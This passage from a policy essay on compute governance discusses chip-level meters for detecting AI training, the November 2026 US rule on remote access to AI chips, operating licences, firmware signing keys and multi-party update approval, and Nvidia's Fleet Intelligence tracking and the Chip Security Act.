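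The example treats each job as a single test, but the published rates apply to 30-second stretches, and an hour contains 120 of them. If the errors were independent, an ordinary job would have a 98% chance of at least one false alarm in any given hour, so a regulator could not act on a single alarm.

Combining results over a longer period should reduce false alarms. In their data-centre simulation, Kimpson and colleagues accumulated evidence over a full day and had three false alarms in 2,000 days without a large training run. At that rate, 980 innocent jobs would produce one or two. But longer observation does not help with a job that always resembles training, such as a program with a regular one-second cycle, because it will look just as suspicious the next day.

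The assumption that none of the other jobs involve training is also unrealistic, since most training is legal. The classifier cannot distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one. If 200 of the 980 permitted jobs were training runs, the classifier would raise about 241 alarms, 92% of them for permitted jobs. Counting operations would rule out the small runs, but it would not separate registered large runs from unregistered ones. That would require matching each job to a register.

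Once the regulator has 50 alarms, it must find out which 20 are justified. The readings are not enough to do this, because all 50 jobs looked like training in them. The regulator could ask the companies for an explanation, but a company hiding a training run would presumably lie about it. The most convincing evidence would be the code, the data and the model, but the regulator would have to learn whose job it was before it could ask for them. A meter with no access to content or customer identities could therefore lead to the exposure of both, and in this example 30 of the 50 customers exposed would be innocent.

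Innocent customers might favour a more intrusive meter. A company that had twice opened its data to inspectors because of false alarms could reasonably prefer a device that automatically checked and cleared its workload. Officials could then present wider access as a way to protect law-abiding firms. This is a prediction, since no regulator operates such a meter yet.

The number of inspections would depend on how suspicious a job had to look before it was flagged. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to set a low bar, accepting more false alarms to catch every training run, and a cloud company to set a higher one to avoid bothering its customers. A law could require several days of consistent evidence before any inspection, which would affect fewer innocent customers but give a forbidden run more time.

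Energy meters similarly push inspectors to look inside the workload. In studying hidden computation, Kimpson and colleagues could reduce the 116% figure to 5.9%, but only by giving the inspector much more information and control, including the ability to rerun the declared work and measure its energy use. To rerun the work, the inspector would need the developer's code and data, or a device that both sides trusted to run them.

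## Enforcing customer and content rules without observing either on the chip

Frequent readings can show that a chip is training a model, but no experiment has used them to identify the customer or the subject of the training data. That gap limits a government only if it has to get those facts from the chip. In November 2026, the United States began to restrict who may rent AI chips abroad and, to some extent, what they may do with them. The rule relies on company records, not a sensor on the chip.

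### Renting chips that a company may not buy

In the early 2020s, US export controls increasingly stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but did not clearly stop them from renting the same chips abroad. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and new data centres there sold computing time to China.

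The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, released an interim final rule on this practice on 16 November 2026. Such rules take effect before public comment. On its web page *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS's concerns include weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

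Under the rule, a supplier needs an export licence to send advanced chips to certain data centres outside the United States. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from listed countries access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The list consists of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company takes the nationality of its ultimate parent, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese.

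A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports with BIS. Each report gives the number of chips, their TPP, the companies involved and those companies' ultimate parents.

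### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers, as figures from the National Law Review show:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
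|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This threshold is low for leading developers, who train on more than 100,000 H100s. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, 758 H100s would take about ten and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

The threshold also differs from a training limit because it restricts how much capacity a company can use at once, regardless of how much work the company has done. A Chinese company that rented 1,500 H100s for one week would exceed it, while one that rented 700 for three years would stay below it despite doing about 70 times as much work. An operation counter would therefore be a poor way to enforce this rule.

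The relevant total also can't be worked out from the chips alone. A data centre with 50,000 H100s might rent 500 of them to Chinese companies and remain under the threshold, while a centre with only 800 would exceed it by renting them all to Chinese companies. Someone has to use customer records to determine which chips count before adding them up.

The count can extend across several data centres if their networks let them share work as a single unit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this requires suppliers to look further down the chain of customers. A company could try to rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Each operator would find a total below the threshold and might not know about the other nine. If the company then trained one model across all ten sites and somebody noticed, BIS could perhaps argue that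 the company had linked them.

### Checking the customer's customers

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows. Under US export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS expects the supplier to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to produce it later. The checks must cover whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Greenberg Traurig says this is meant to stop companies from evading the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

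Suppose a data centre in Norway orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 900 of them to a Norwegian company with a parent in Shanghai. Before shipping, the supplier asks the data centre about its customers. If the data centre names the Shanghai parent, the supplier has to apply for a licence, because 900 H100s come to about 14.2 million TPP. BIS then decides on the application case by case.

The data centre might instead reply that its customer list is confidential. Under the rule, this refusal is a red flag, and unless the supplier can resolve it, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. The same applies if the data centre cannot find out who owns a customer. In both cases, the supplier's safest course is to keep the chips until it gets an answer or a licence.

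This presumption replaces much of what a sensor might otherwise do. BIS makes access to new chips depend on disclosure, so it does not have to discover for itself who is using the chips in Norway. The supplier, who wants the sale, has to get the facts from the data centre's operator, who wants the chips.

The same pressure can affect customers whom the rule does not cover. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that an "opaque reseller or broker arrangement" could trigger the licence requirement even in an allied country. It advises data centres to screen the people behind each customer, get statements of how customers will use the chips, and write audit and suspension rights into their contracts. A cautious data centre might turn away an honest company only because its ownership is complicated.

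### Chips that are already installed

The rule also applies to chips that left the United States before it existed. US export regulations cover some changes that happen entirely within a foreign country, called in-country transfers. BIS counts a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack. Chips already in a foreign data centre can therefore need a new authorization when their use changes, according to a guide in the National Law Review (2026).

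If the Norwegian data centre bought its chips for local customers and later began renting 900 of them to the Shanghai company's subsidiary, it would need a licence itself. The requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. Suppliers must now tell buyers about this requirement when they ship chips without a licence.

Data centres that were already selling this much computing power to companies from listed countries have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift.

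The permitted uses of an installed chip became narrower for its owner without a firmware update or any other change to the hardware. A meter built to record only operations would not have made it harder to narrow them.

### Rules about what the computing is for

The customer part of the rule extends beyond the company that signs the rental contract. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the requirement can also apply when a customer from an unlisted country trains models for a company from a listed one, takes part in training them, or provides it with models. A French developer that rented 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a Chinese bank could bring the data centre within the rule because of whom the model was for, regardless of who owned the developer.

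The licence requirement does not apply when a data centre provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or posts on a social network. Its designers and users must intend it only for ranking, filtering or suggesting commercial products, services or content. A system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations.

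No proposed aggregate meter could check this distinction reliably. Engineers can build a recommender on the same kind of network as a chatbot, and a reading of operations or energy does not show whether the output is a ranked list of products or a paragraph of text. BIS relies on a report from the supplier instead. According to Katten, the report includes the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks the supplier has made. It therefore also contains a claim about what the chips are computing.

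The exemption may be narrower than it looks. Katten notes that BIS says in its introduction to the rule that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. This appears to contradict the exemption, and Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

| Part of the rule | What officials need to know | Where they can find it |
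|---|---|---|
| More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | How much capacity companies from listed countries can use | Specification sheets and rental contracts |
| Company from a listed country | Who ultimately owns or controls the customer | The data centre's customer files and company registers |
| Model for a company from a listed country | Who will receive the model | The customer's statements and contracts |
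| Recommender exemption | Whether the system only ranks, filters or suggests | The supplier's report |

The recommender exemption is a mild content rule because it distinguishes kinds of system without prohibiting any subject or opinion, and a company that fails to qualify can still apply for a licence. Earlier US policy came closer to judging what a model could do. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 warning from BIS to foreign companies about training models for Chinese companies. Like the exemption, the warning did not involve a chip sensor. If such a model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, the company that trained it could be added to the Entity List, a US blacklist that restricts exports to the companies on it.

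### Whether BIS has the authority

Export law plainly covers shipments of chips, but renting out computing time is a service. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology.

BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The bill attracted some support from both parties but has not become law. WilmerHale concludes it is unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for every part of the new rule.

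BIS has tried to stay within its existing powers by attaching the requirement to hardware. A supplier needs permission to ship a chip that it knows will go to a particular use, and an owner needs permission to change the use of a chip it already holds. This reasoning is strongest for new shipments and harder to defend when a data centre only accepts a new customer, since the owner, building and machines stay the same.

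BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

Since October 2023, a licence requirement has applied to chips "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a listed country. Many companies read this as covering chips that such an entity would buy or receive. BIS now maintains that the phrase has always covered data centres where a company from a listed country remotely uses more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement under this reading to report themselves.

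If BIS is right, some data centres broke the law for three years while believing they complied. The National Law Review article about the toaster is openly sceptical. Whether or not BIS is right, it made two changes at once. It announced the new threshold as a new rule, but presented its wider reading of three old words as no change at all. The wider reading is closer to what Koops meant by function creep, although here lawyers noticed it within days.

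Neither change required a vote in Congress or new equipment. A law can restrain an agency only as far as courts enforce the law's wording, and the first deadline for data centres may arrive before a court has considered this law.

### Operating licences step by step

A government that relies on suppliers and data centres has to wait for them to act. It could stop the chips more directly with an operating licence that each chip checks before running at full speed.

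James Petrie's offline-licensing design of 2024 is meant to work even for a chip with no internet connection. With the details that O'Gara and colleagues add, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique number and installs firmware that contains the regulator's public key.
2. The owner sends the regulator a list of its chips and asks for permission to run them.
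3. The regulator decides. If it agrees, it signs a short file for each chip that contains the chip's number, an allowance of work and a serial number.
4. The owner loads the file onto the chip, perhaps from a memory stick.
5. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the file contains its own number and that it has not used this serial number before.
6. The chip runs, and its meter subtracts the work from the allowance.
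7. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads another file.

An allowance of work suits a chip without an outside connection because the chip has no trustworthy source for the date. The owner could set the chip's clock back to make an expired licence look valid, but could not reverse a counter that only goes up.

In the earlier example, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a licence for 30 days of full use would allow about 10²¹. If the regulator refused to renew it, a busy chip would stop within a month. An owner who expected a refusal could make the allowance last ten months by running the chip at a tenth of its speed. A regulator that wanted to cut companies off quickly would therefore have to issue smaller allowances more often, which would mean more work for honest owners as well.

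The regulator makes its decision in step 3, away from the chip, and can base it on anything. The chip enforces a customer rule if the regulator refuses because the owner has a Chinese parent company, and a content rule if it refuses because the owner will not let auditors read its training data. The counter works the same way in both cases and stops at the same number.

A cloud company usually owns the chips, so the regulator might not know who is renting them. The regulator could require a list of customers before each renewal. Governments already attach conditions like this to export licences. A US rule on chip sales to China, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the amount that goes to customers in the United States. It also requires buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, and an independent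 laboratory to examine every shipment before it leaves. A regulator could put similar conditions in an operating licence. If an owner broke them, its chips would stop when the allowance ran out.

An owner with the right equipment might defeat Petrie's firmware version by tampering with the chip, though doing this reliably to thousands of chips would be expensive. The Chip Security Act and a licensing proposal from Representative Bill Foster would also move some enforcement of export controls onto the hardware.

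A designer who wanted to make customer rules harder to enforce would have to leave out the licence check, because the chip in this design has no sensor for customer identity to remove.

### Cloud companies as record keepers

A regulator can seek the records themselves from the companies that rent out the chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues proposed that these companies secure the models and equipment in their data centres, keep records for the government, verify what customers are doing, and enforce rules by restricting or ending a customer's access.

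Record keeping is the easiest of these because a cloud company's billing records already link an amount of computation to a name, which an operation counter cannot do.

Verification is harder, because a cloud company cannot check what a customer's model was trained on without access to the customer's files. The company can still ask the customer to state this in a contract. A false answer gives the company grounds to close the account and might expose the customer to prosecution.

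A cloud company can also enforce rules quickly, since it can suspend an account within minutes of deciding to. The decision may take much longer, because the company has to receive an order or discover a violation, work out which accounts are involved, and accept the loss of income. It might also go to court or complain publicly, which gives its customers some protection they would not have if a regulator could stop the chips on its own.

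This approach does not work for a developer that owns its data centre, because there is no landlord to keep the records or close the account. But a company with tens of thousands of chips is hard to overlook, and its own government can order it to comply directly. The remote-access rule reaches such a company abroad through its chip supplier, but only when the company wants to buy more chips or when BIS can act against it over the chips it already has.

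### How much protection limited observation still gives

Supporters of aggregate-only meters can reasonably reply that rules relying on intermediaries work only as well as the intermediaries do, who may be slow, careless or dishonest. If the chip cannot supply the missing facts, a government has to spend more money and effort to enforce a customer or content rule, and will catch fewer people who break it. On this view, limited observation is worth having even if such rules remain possible.

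The delay can be long. A large training run might last 90 days. If investigators took six months to trace a customer's owners, the model would have been finished for three months by then, and the company could have moved it to another country.

False ownership records are a more basic problem. Suppose a Chinese company pays a Singaporean businessman to set up a firm in his own name and rent 2,000 H100s from the Norwegian data centre. The data centre checks the company register and finds a Singaporean owner. The supplier gets honest answers from the data centre and ships the chips, so the rule fails even though everyone in the chain made the required checks.

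Something like this may already be happening with the chips themselves. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. This suspicion does not show how common evasion is, and successful evasion rarely leaves a public record. BIS evidently expects some evasion, because it has threatened import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate it.

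But a chip that observed more would do little to uncover the Singaporean's arrangement. Ownership is a legal fact about companies, and his agreement with the company paying him would not appear in the weights or training data, even if the chip could read all of both. Chinese text in the training data might arouse suspicion, but plenty of companies outside China train on it too. Investigators would learn more from bank transfers, informants and login locations, none of which require a chip meter.

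The reply is therefore weak for customer rules. Intermediaries make enforcement slow and unreliable, but most of the difficulty comes from the records, and leaving a sensor off the chip adds little. An operating licence would also remove part of the delay. Once officials had decided that the Singaporean's firm was a front, they could refuse to renew the licences for the chips it was using without having to persuade the data centre to cooperate, although they would need its records to find the right chips.

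Content rules are different because some of the missing facts are on the chip. Suppose a government forbids developers to train models on certain political writings. It could require every developer to sign a declaration of compliance before renewing their operating licences. If the meter recorded only operations, a developer who signed falsely would have a good chance of escaping detection. A device with FlexHEG's access could check the training data directly, if someone had written a workable test for the forbidden texts. Limited observation would therefore make this rule much harder to enforce against developers willing to lie.

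Few large companies would be in that position. A leading developer has thousands of employees, any of whom might report it, and a great deal of property that a government could seize. If it released the model, officials could ask the model about the forbidden writings, and detailed answers would suggest that the company had trained on them. Most such companies would probably obey without any inspection of their chips. The remote-access rule similarly relies on suppliers and data centres complying because they want to keep buying and selling hardware.

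A simple counter that cannot read content would therefore most protect small groups that can plausibly hide what they are doing, such as dissidents or researchers who rent a hundred chips and keep the resulting model to themselves. They would still have to give the cloud company a name, and a government that already knew whom it wanted to stop could order the company to close the account.

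## How limits on observation can be widened after chips are sold

A counter that cannot read content protects the chip's owner only until someone changes what it reads. An accelerator may stay in use for three years or more, and in that time a new government can take office, the manufacturer can change its policy, or an engineer can release an update. How long a limit lasts depends largely on whether it is set in software or built into the hardware. For example, a counter might report only a daily count of operations because of one line in a configuration file, or because no wire connects it to the chip's memory.

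### Four places to put a limit

The table lists the limits from easiest to hardest to undo. The time in the last row is Petrie and Aarne's estimate. The other times are rough and assume that the people involved cooperate.

| Where the limit is | Who can undo it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A setting | The data centre's operator, or anyone who can give the operator orders | Minutes |
| Ordinary software | The publisher, if the operator installs the new version | Days to weeks |
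| Signed firmware | Whoever holds the signing key | Weeks to months |
| Missing circuitry | The chip's designer and manufacturer | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips from leading AI work |

A limit that is only a software setting is easy to change, as Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, shows. An agent (a small program on each server) sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service, by default once a minute. According to Nvidia's *Configuration* guide, the operator can choose any interval from one second to 24 hours by editing a text file and restarting the agent. Going from a minute to a second would raise the number of reports from 1,440 a day to 86,400. Rahman and Tajdari recognized training with 98.2% accuracy from one-second readings, and the agent collects most of the quantities they used. Changing the interval could therefore make readings collected for maintenance fairly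 good at detecting training.

Software takes longer to change because the publisher has to write a new version and the operator has to install it. This can still happen quickly. Nvidia released version 0.3.4 of its agent on 3 March 2026 and version 1.2.1 eight weeks later, on 28 April. An operator who controls the server can also replace the program or feed it false numbers, so a regulator could not rely much on the software either.

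*Secure boot* makes a chip's firmware harder for the owner to alter. Whenever the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, and it runs nothing else. Attackers can sometimes defeat the check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment, but they need physical access. The manufacturer needs only its own key to sign firmware that reads memory as well as counting operations, and the chip would run it.

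Some devices also have *rollback protection*, which stops the owner from reinstalling older firmware. It is meant to keep attackers from bringing back versions with known flaws. On a chip meter, it would also keep the owner from restoring a version that observed less.

If the circuitry is missing, manufacturers have to make new chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add a change to all the leading designs. They also use an analysis of Nvidia's installed chips by Epoch AI, a research institute, which suggests that an old generation stays useful for the most advanced work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. Adding the two ranges gives 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work until the old chips are no longer useful for the most advanced work.

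This estimate assumes that the world's total computing power keeps growing fast. If growth slowed, older chips and their limits would matter for longer. But a government could start using meters that observe more before the old chips disappeared, because those meters would reach the newest and fastest chips first, which the largest developers buy.

Leaving a wire out of the counter also doesn't help much if something else in the server can read the same data. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia accelerator contains 10 to 40 small processors. Some of these power a system processor that has "full access to everything in the GPU", including the memory controllers. If a counter runs as firmware on that processor, only its program keeps it from reading the weights.

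A regulator might also add an external device. Nvidia supports a feature that lets other companies' components read an accelerator's memory directly, and some of its server racks may have spare slots where such a component would fit. As of April 2025, Nvidia's confidential-computing feature blocked this access, and a skilled operator might be able to fake the readings. But Petrie and Aarne expect that adding parts to existing accelerators would take less time than building new ones, so a government that did this could get around the limit sooner than the table suggests.

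### The signing key as a target

Secure boot lets whoever holds the signing key control what the firmware does, so anyone who wants to change the firmware has a reason to seek access to the key. The best-known example is the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple.

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work, but could not open it without the passcode. The phone imposed longer and longer waits after wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten. The phone's software set these limits, and the phone would run only software that Apple had signed. On 16 February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI by supplying a version of the software that lacked these limits and would run only on that phone.

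With such software, the FBI could have used a computer to try passcodes until one worked, and a four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities. FBI engineers might have been able to write the software themselves if they had Apple's source code, but the software would have been useless without Apple's signature. In March, prosecutors suggested in a footnote to a brief that Apple could hand over the source code and the signing key if it preferred not to write the software itself.

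Apple fought the order, partly because a court could then demand the same for other phones. At the end of March, the government said it had got into the phone with outside help and withdrew its request. No higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

A regulator that wanted to inspect one company's training data could similarly ask a court to make the manufacturer sign firmware that lets the meters observe more, but only on that company's chips. Other owners might never find out, because their chips would still run the published version.

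The comparison with Apple applies only to limits set in firmware. The iPhone already held the data the FBI wanted, and software signed by Apple would have removed a barrier to reading it. If a counter has no physical connection to the training data, and nothing else on the chip can pass the data to it, signed firmware cannot let the counter read that data. Apple was also willing to resist in public, and a chipmaker that depends on export licences from the same government may be less willing.

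### Approval by several parties

FlexHEG would be an obvious target for such an order because its guarantee processor could read workloads from the start. Its designers therefore propose several restrictions on updates.

One safeguard is to divide the power to approve updates. Each guarantee processor would store the public keys of the parties who can approve updates, and would accept a new version only if enough of those parties had signed it. If the rule required five signatures out of seven, a court order against one party would produce one signature, and the government would still need four more. In their report on international uses, Aarne and Petrie prefer a small group of major states that must all agree.

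They would reverse the requirement for operating licences, so that a signature from any one of these states could keep a chip running. No state acting alone could then add a rule or switch off another state's chips.

Unanimity makes rules hard to widen, but it also slows urgent changes and lets the state that worries least about a risk decide for everyone. A majority rule is faster but protects each member less. If a change needs five signatures out of seven, a state with one key cannot block it alone, so the others could approve a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly in that state. A state would need three keys to have a veto.

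The number of signers also matters little if they are not independent. Five American agencies and companies would count as five parties, but one American statute might compel them all to sign.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that different updates could need different levels of approval. Replacing the whole system might take a large majority, while changing a number within an agreed range might take a smaller one. This would be practical for routine adjustments, but the reporting interval is also a number. If its agreed range ran from one second to one day, the smaller majority could make the meter reveal far more by shortening the interval, without adding any new kind of reading.

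The approval rule also doesn't ensure that updates are public. Showing a signature proves that a party signed an update, but Petrie and Aarne note that proving a party did *not* sign one would probably require evidence from every device that holds its private key. If enough signers cooperated, they could secretly approve a version for a single data centre. They could also approve an update that changes the approval rule, so that the next one needed only three signatures.

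### Rules that expire

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each firmware version expires after a limited time, perhaps three months. The chip then locks until the owner installs a current version.

Unlike the expiry dates in the PATRIOT Act, which restrain the government, this one restrains the owner, who loses the use of the chip. It is meant to prevent owners from ignoring new rules. If a government has won approval for wider observation, the expiry date helps it impose the change on every chip within three months.

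Expiry would also give each approver a way to threaten the rest, because any state could shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign the next version. Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version. But with three approvers, any two could then refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to a stricter version and then secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres. Other states could request proof from its chips of which version they were running, but the state might claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key inside a device that numbers every signature and won't sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

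### A fixed baseline and rules about future rules

A *baseline* would guarantee some uses of the chip that no update could take away. For example, a chip in a small enough cluster with slow outside connections might always be allowed to run any computation. The baseline might also let a chip keep running models that the authorities had once approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights and point out that it would prevent universal censorship of small models.

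This could protect researchers with a few dozen chips better than a simple counter would, since it would limit what a regulator could forbid as well as what it could observe. But the baseline has to be permanent to offer much protection, which makes mistakes hard to correct. Engineers could not repair a security flaw in it without the owners' cooperation. A generous baseline would also permit more dangerous work as algorithms improved, while a very small one would protect almost nobody. Aarne and Petrie expect that building a baseline into early versions would be very challenging.

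The device could also restrict the content of later rules. For instance, it might refuse any update that reads training data, which would give flexHEG nearly the same limits as an aggregate-only meter. But it is hard to write such a restriction so that a program can apply it. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could robustly define a ban on rules that disadvantage particular states. A ban on reading training data is clearer, but an update that complied with it might still infer something about the data from the chip's intermediate results.

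A *ratchet* is a simpler restriction that lets rules become more permissive but never stricter. Designers could create one by never forcing owners to update, since owners would then install a new version only if it was an improvement for them. A later government could not add a requirement for the chips to report home, but it also could not add a rule in response to a new danger or make owners fix a flaw that let them evade the old rules. A government that knew it could never tighten the rules might also ask for very wide access at the start.

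The simple form of the ratchet works only if owners are free to refuse an update. A company that needs its supplier's next generation of chips may feel that it can't refuse any of the supplier's requests.

### How Fleet Intelligence became a requirement

In December 2025, Nvidia announced its monitoring software as an optional service that customers would install themselves. It was meant to help operators find overheating or failing chips, stay within their power budgets and see how heavily they were using their machines. The software could read a chip's configuration but not change it, and Nvidia said again that its chips had no kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking.

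The dashboard also showed where the chips were, which suggested it could help stop smuggling. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs thought it was unlikely to help much because operators could decline to take part.

Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026, free of charge. By then it included attestation, which Nvidia had not mentioned in the December announcement. The chip signs measurements of its firmware, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values every day or on request. Nvidia presented this as a way for customers to confirm that their chips were genuine and correctly configured. It works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on older chips such as the H100.

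In early November, cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, which get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The software remained voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used it.

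Nvidia announced the wider requirement on 30 November, two weeks after BIS released its remote-access rule and a day before Nvidia's chief executive was due to face congressional committees. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, some cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify which chips they had and where the chips were, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia would also visit customers' sites after delivery. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

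TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties or enforcement procedures for the requirement. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) added that the company had not given a start date or said how it would check location.

### Whether the data widened

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects and why. Together with the configuration guide, it gives this picture:

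| Type of data | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Power, temperature, clock speeds, memory in use, errors | On, every minute |
| Inventory | Chip serial numbers, server name, public internet address, driver version | On, every hour |
| Attestation | Signed measurements of the chip's firmware | On, every day |

Every category of reading is on by default. This includes the profiling component, which covers activity inside the chip, although both of the guide's worked examples switch it off. Only extra functions start switched off, such as saving the readings to local files instead of sending them.

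The operator can exclude any component. It can also stop all exports with a single command, as Nvidia's *Usage* guide explains.

The published lists include details that would help an auditor identify the operator and its equipment, but not model weights, training data or the names of the operator's customers. A serial number can be matched with Nvidia's sales records, and a public internet address usually points to a country. Someone determined to cheat could still get around both checks by moving a chip and sending its reports through a machine somewhere else.

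The purpose and coverage of Fleet Intelligence clearly widened between December 2025 and November 2026, but there is much less evidence that the range of its readings did. The first announcement already covered power, temperature, utilization, memory bandwidth, the links between chips, configuration and errors. Nvidia listed identical categories for the March and April versions of the agent, although a category can gain new readings without a change of name. The main addition in the published descriptions is attestation, which helps an auditor by making a chip's identity harder to fake but reveals nothing more about what a customer is computing.

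Location data may still expand. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reported that the cloud companies would have to supply "additional information" about where their chips were. This could mean that they must share what the tool already records or that Nvidia will collect something new.

Nvidia did not design Fleet Intelligence to observe as little as possible, so its history is not a test of an aggregate-only meter. But a meter that sent only a serial number and a daily count could have changed in the same way. The changes affected who had to take part and who would use the results, and a limit on readings controls neither. Nvidia made them in less than a year, without replacing a chip or needing a vote by any legislature.

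The requirement could have been narrower. An auditor looking for smuggled chips needs to know which chips a company has and where they are, but not how busy they are every minute. An operator can already set the agent to send the inventory without the telemetry. It is unclear whether companies that must now use the tool are allowed to do this.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a legal requirement to track exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes the bill's original form. It had two stages:

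1. Within 180 days, exporters would have to equip advanced AI chips with a way to verify their location. They would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.
2. The Commerce and Defense Departments would study further mechanisms, such as protection against tampering or a way to slow chips down. These could become mandatory within two years if officials considered them appropriate.

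The bill excluded consumer hardware. It also prohibited features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, which is a weaker restriction than a ban on kill switches.

Officials conducting the study would plan for a wider scope before the first mechanism was in use. This is more open than function creep in Koops's sense, because legislators could read the provision and debate it. But a member of Congress who wanted only location checks would also be voting for a study that could lead to slowing chips down.

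Location checks could create demand for more monitoring. Critics cited by CSIS point out that a chip in Singapore would have the same location whether an American university or a Chinese military contractor was using it. An official frustrated by this could reasonably ask for readings on its use. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce monitor how chips were used after export.

The same critics say that a major change to a chip's design takes two to three years, so companies would have to use software or firmware to meet the 180-day deadline. Supporters see this flexibility as an advantage because a software update can be less invasive than new hardware. Using software or firmware would also make it easiest for later officials to change what the mechanism does.

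Adding location checks through a firmware update would be cheap. CSIS estimates that the update would cost less than $1 million, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 trusted servers around the world, which would help estimate a chip's location from its replies. By comparison, designing a leading AI chip costs at least $500 million. The low cost makes location checks more practical, but it also means that cost would not be much of an obstacle to similar changes later.

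The bill may not require a signal from the chip. According to Infobae, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, the bill would also accept site inspections or sworn statements from companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the requirements in March 2026 as untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could comply but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this.

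By November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*). Hakeem Jeffries, who was expected to become Speaker of the House in January, said he would work to keep the Senate's chip provisions in the final bill. The Trump administration had not endorsed them.

Lawmakers were still pressing for the act's inclusion at the start of December, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, which suggested that Nvidia's new tracking requirement could address some of their concerns. If so, the requirement might reduce the pressure for a law. Exporters would then avoid a statutory duty, but the tracking would also lack any limits that Congress might have written.

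### Foster's licensing proposal

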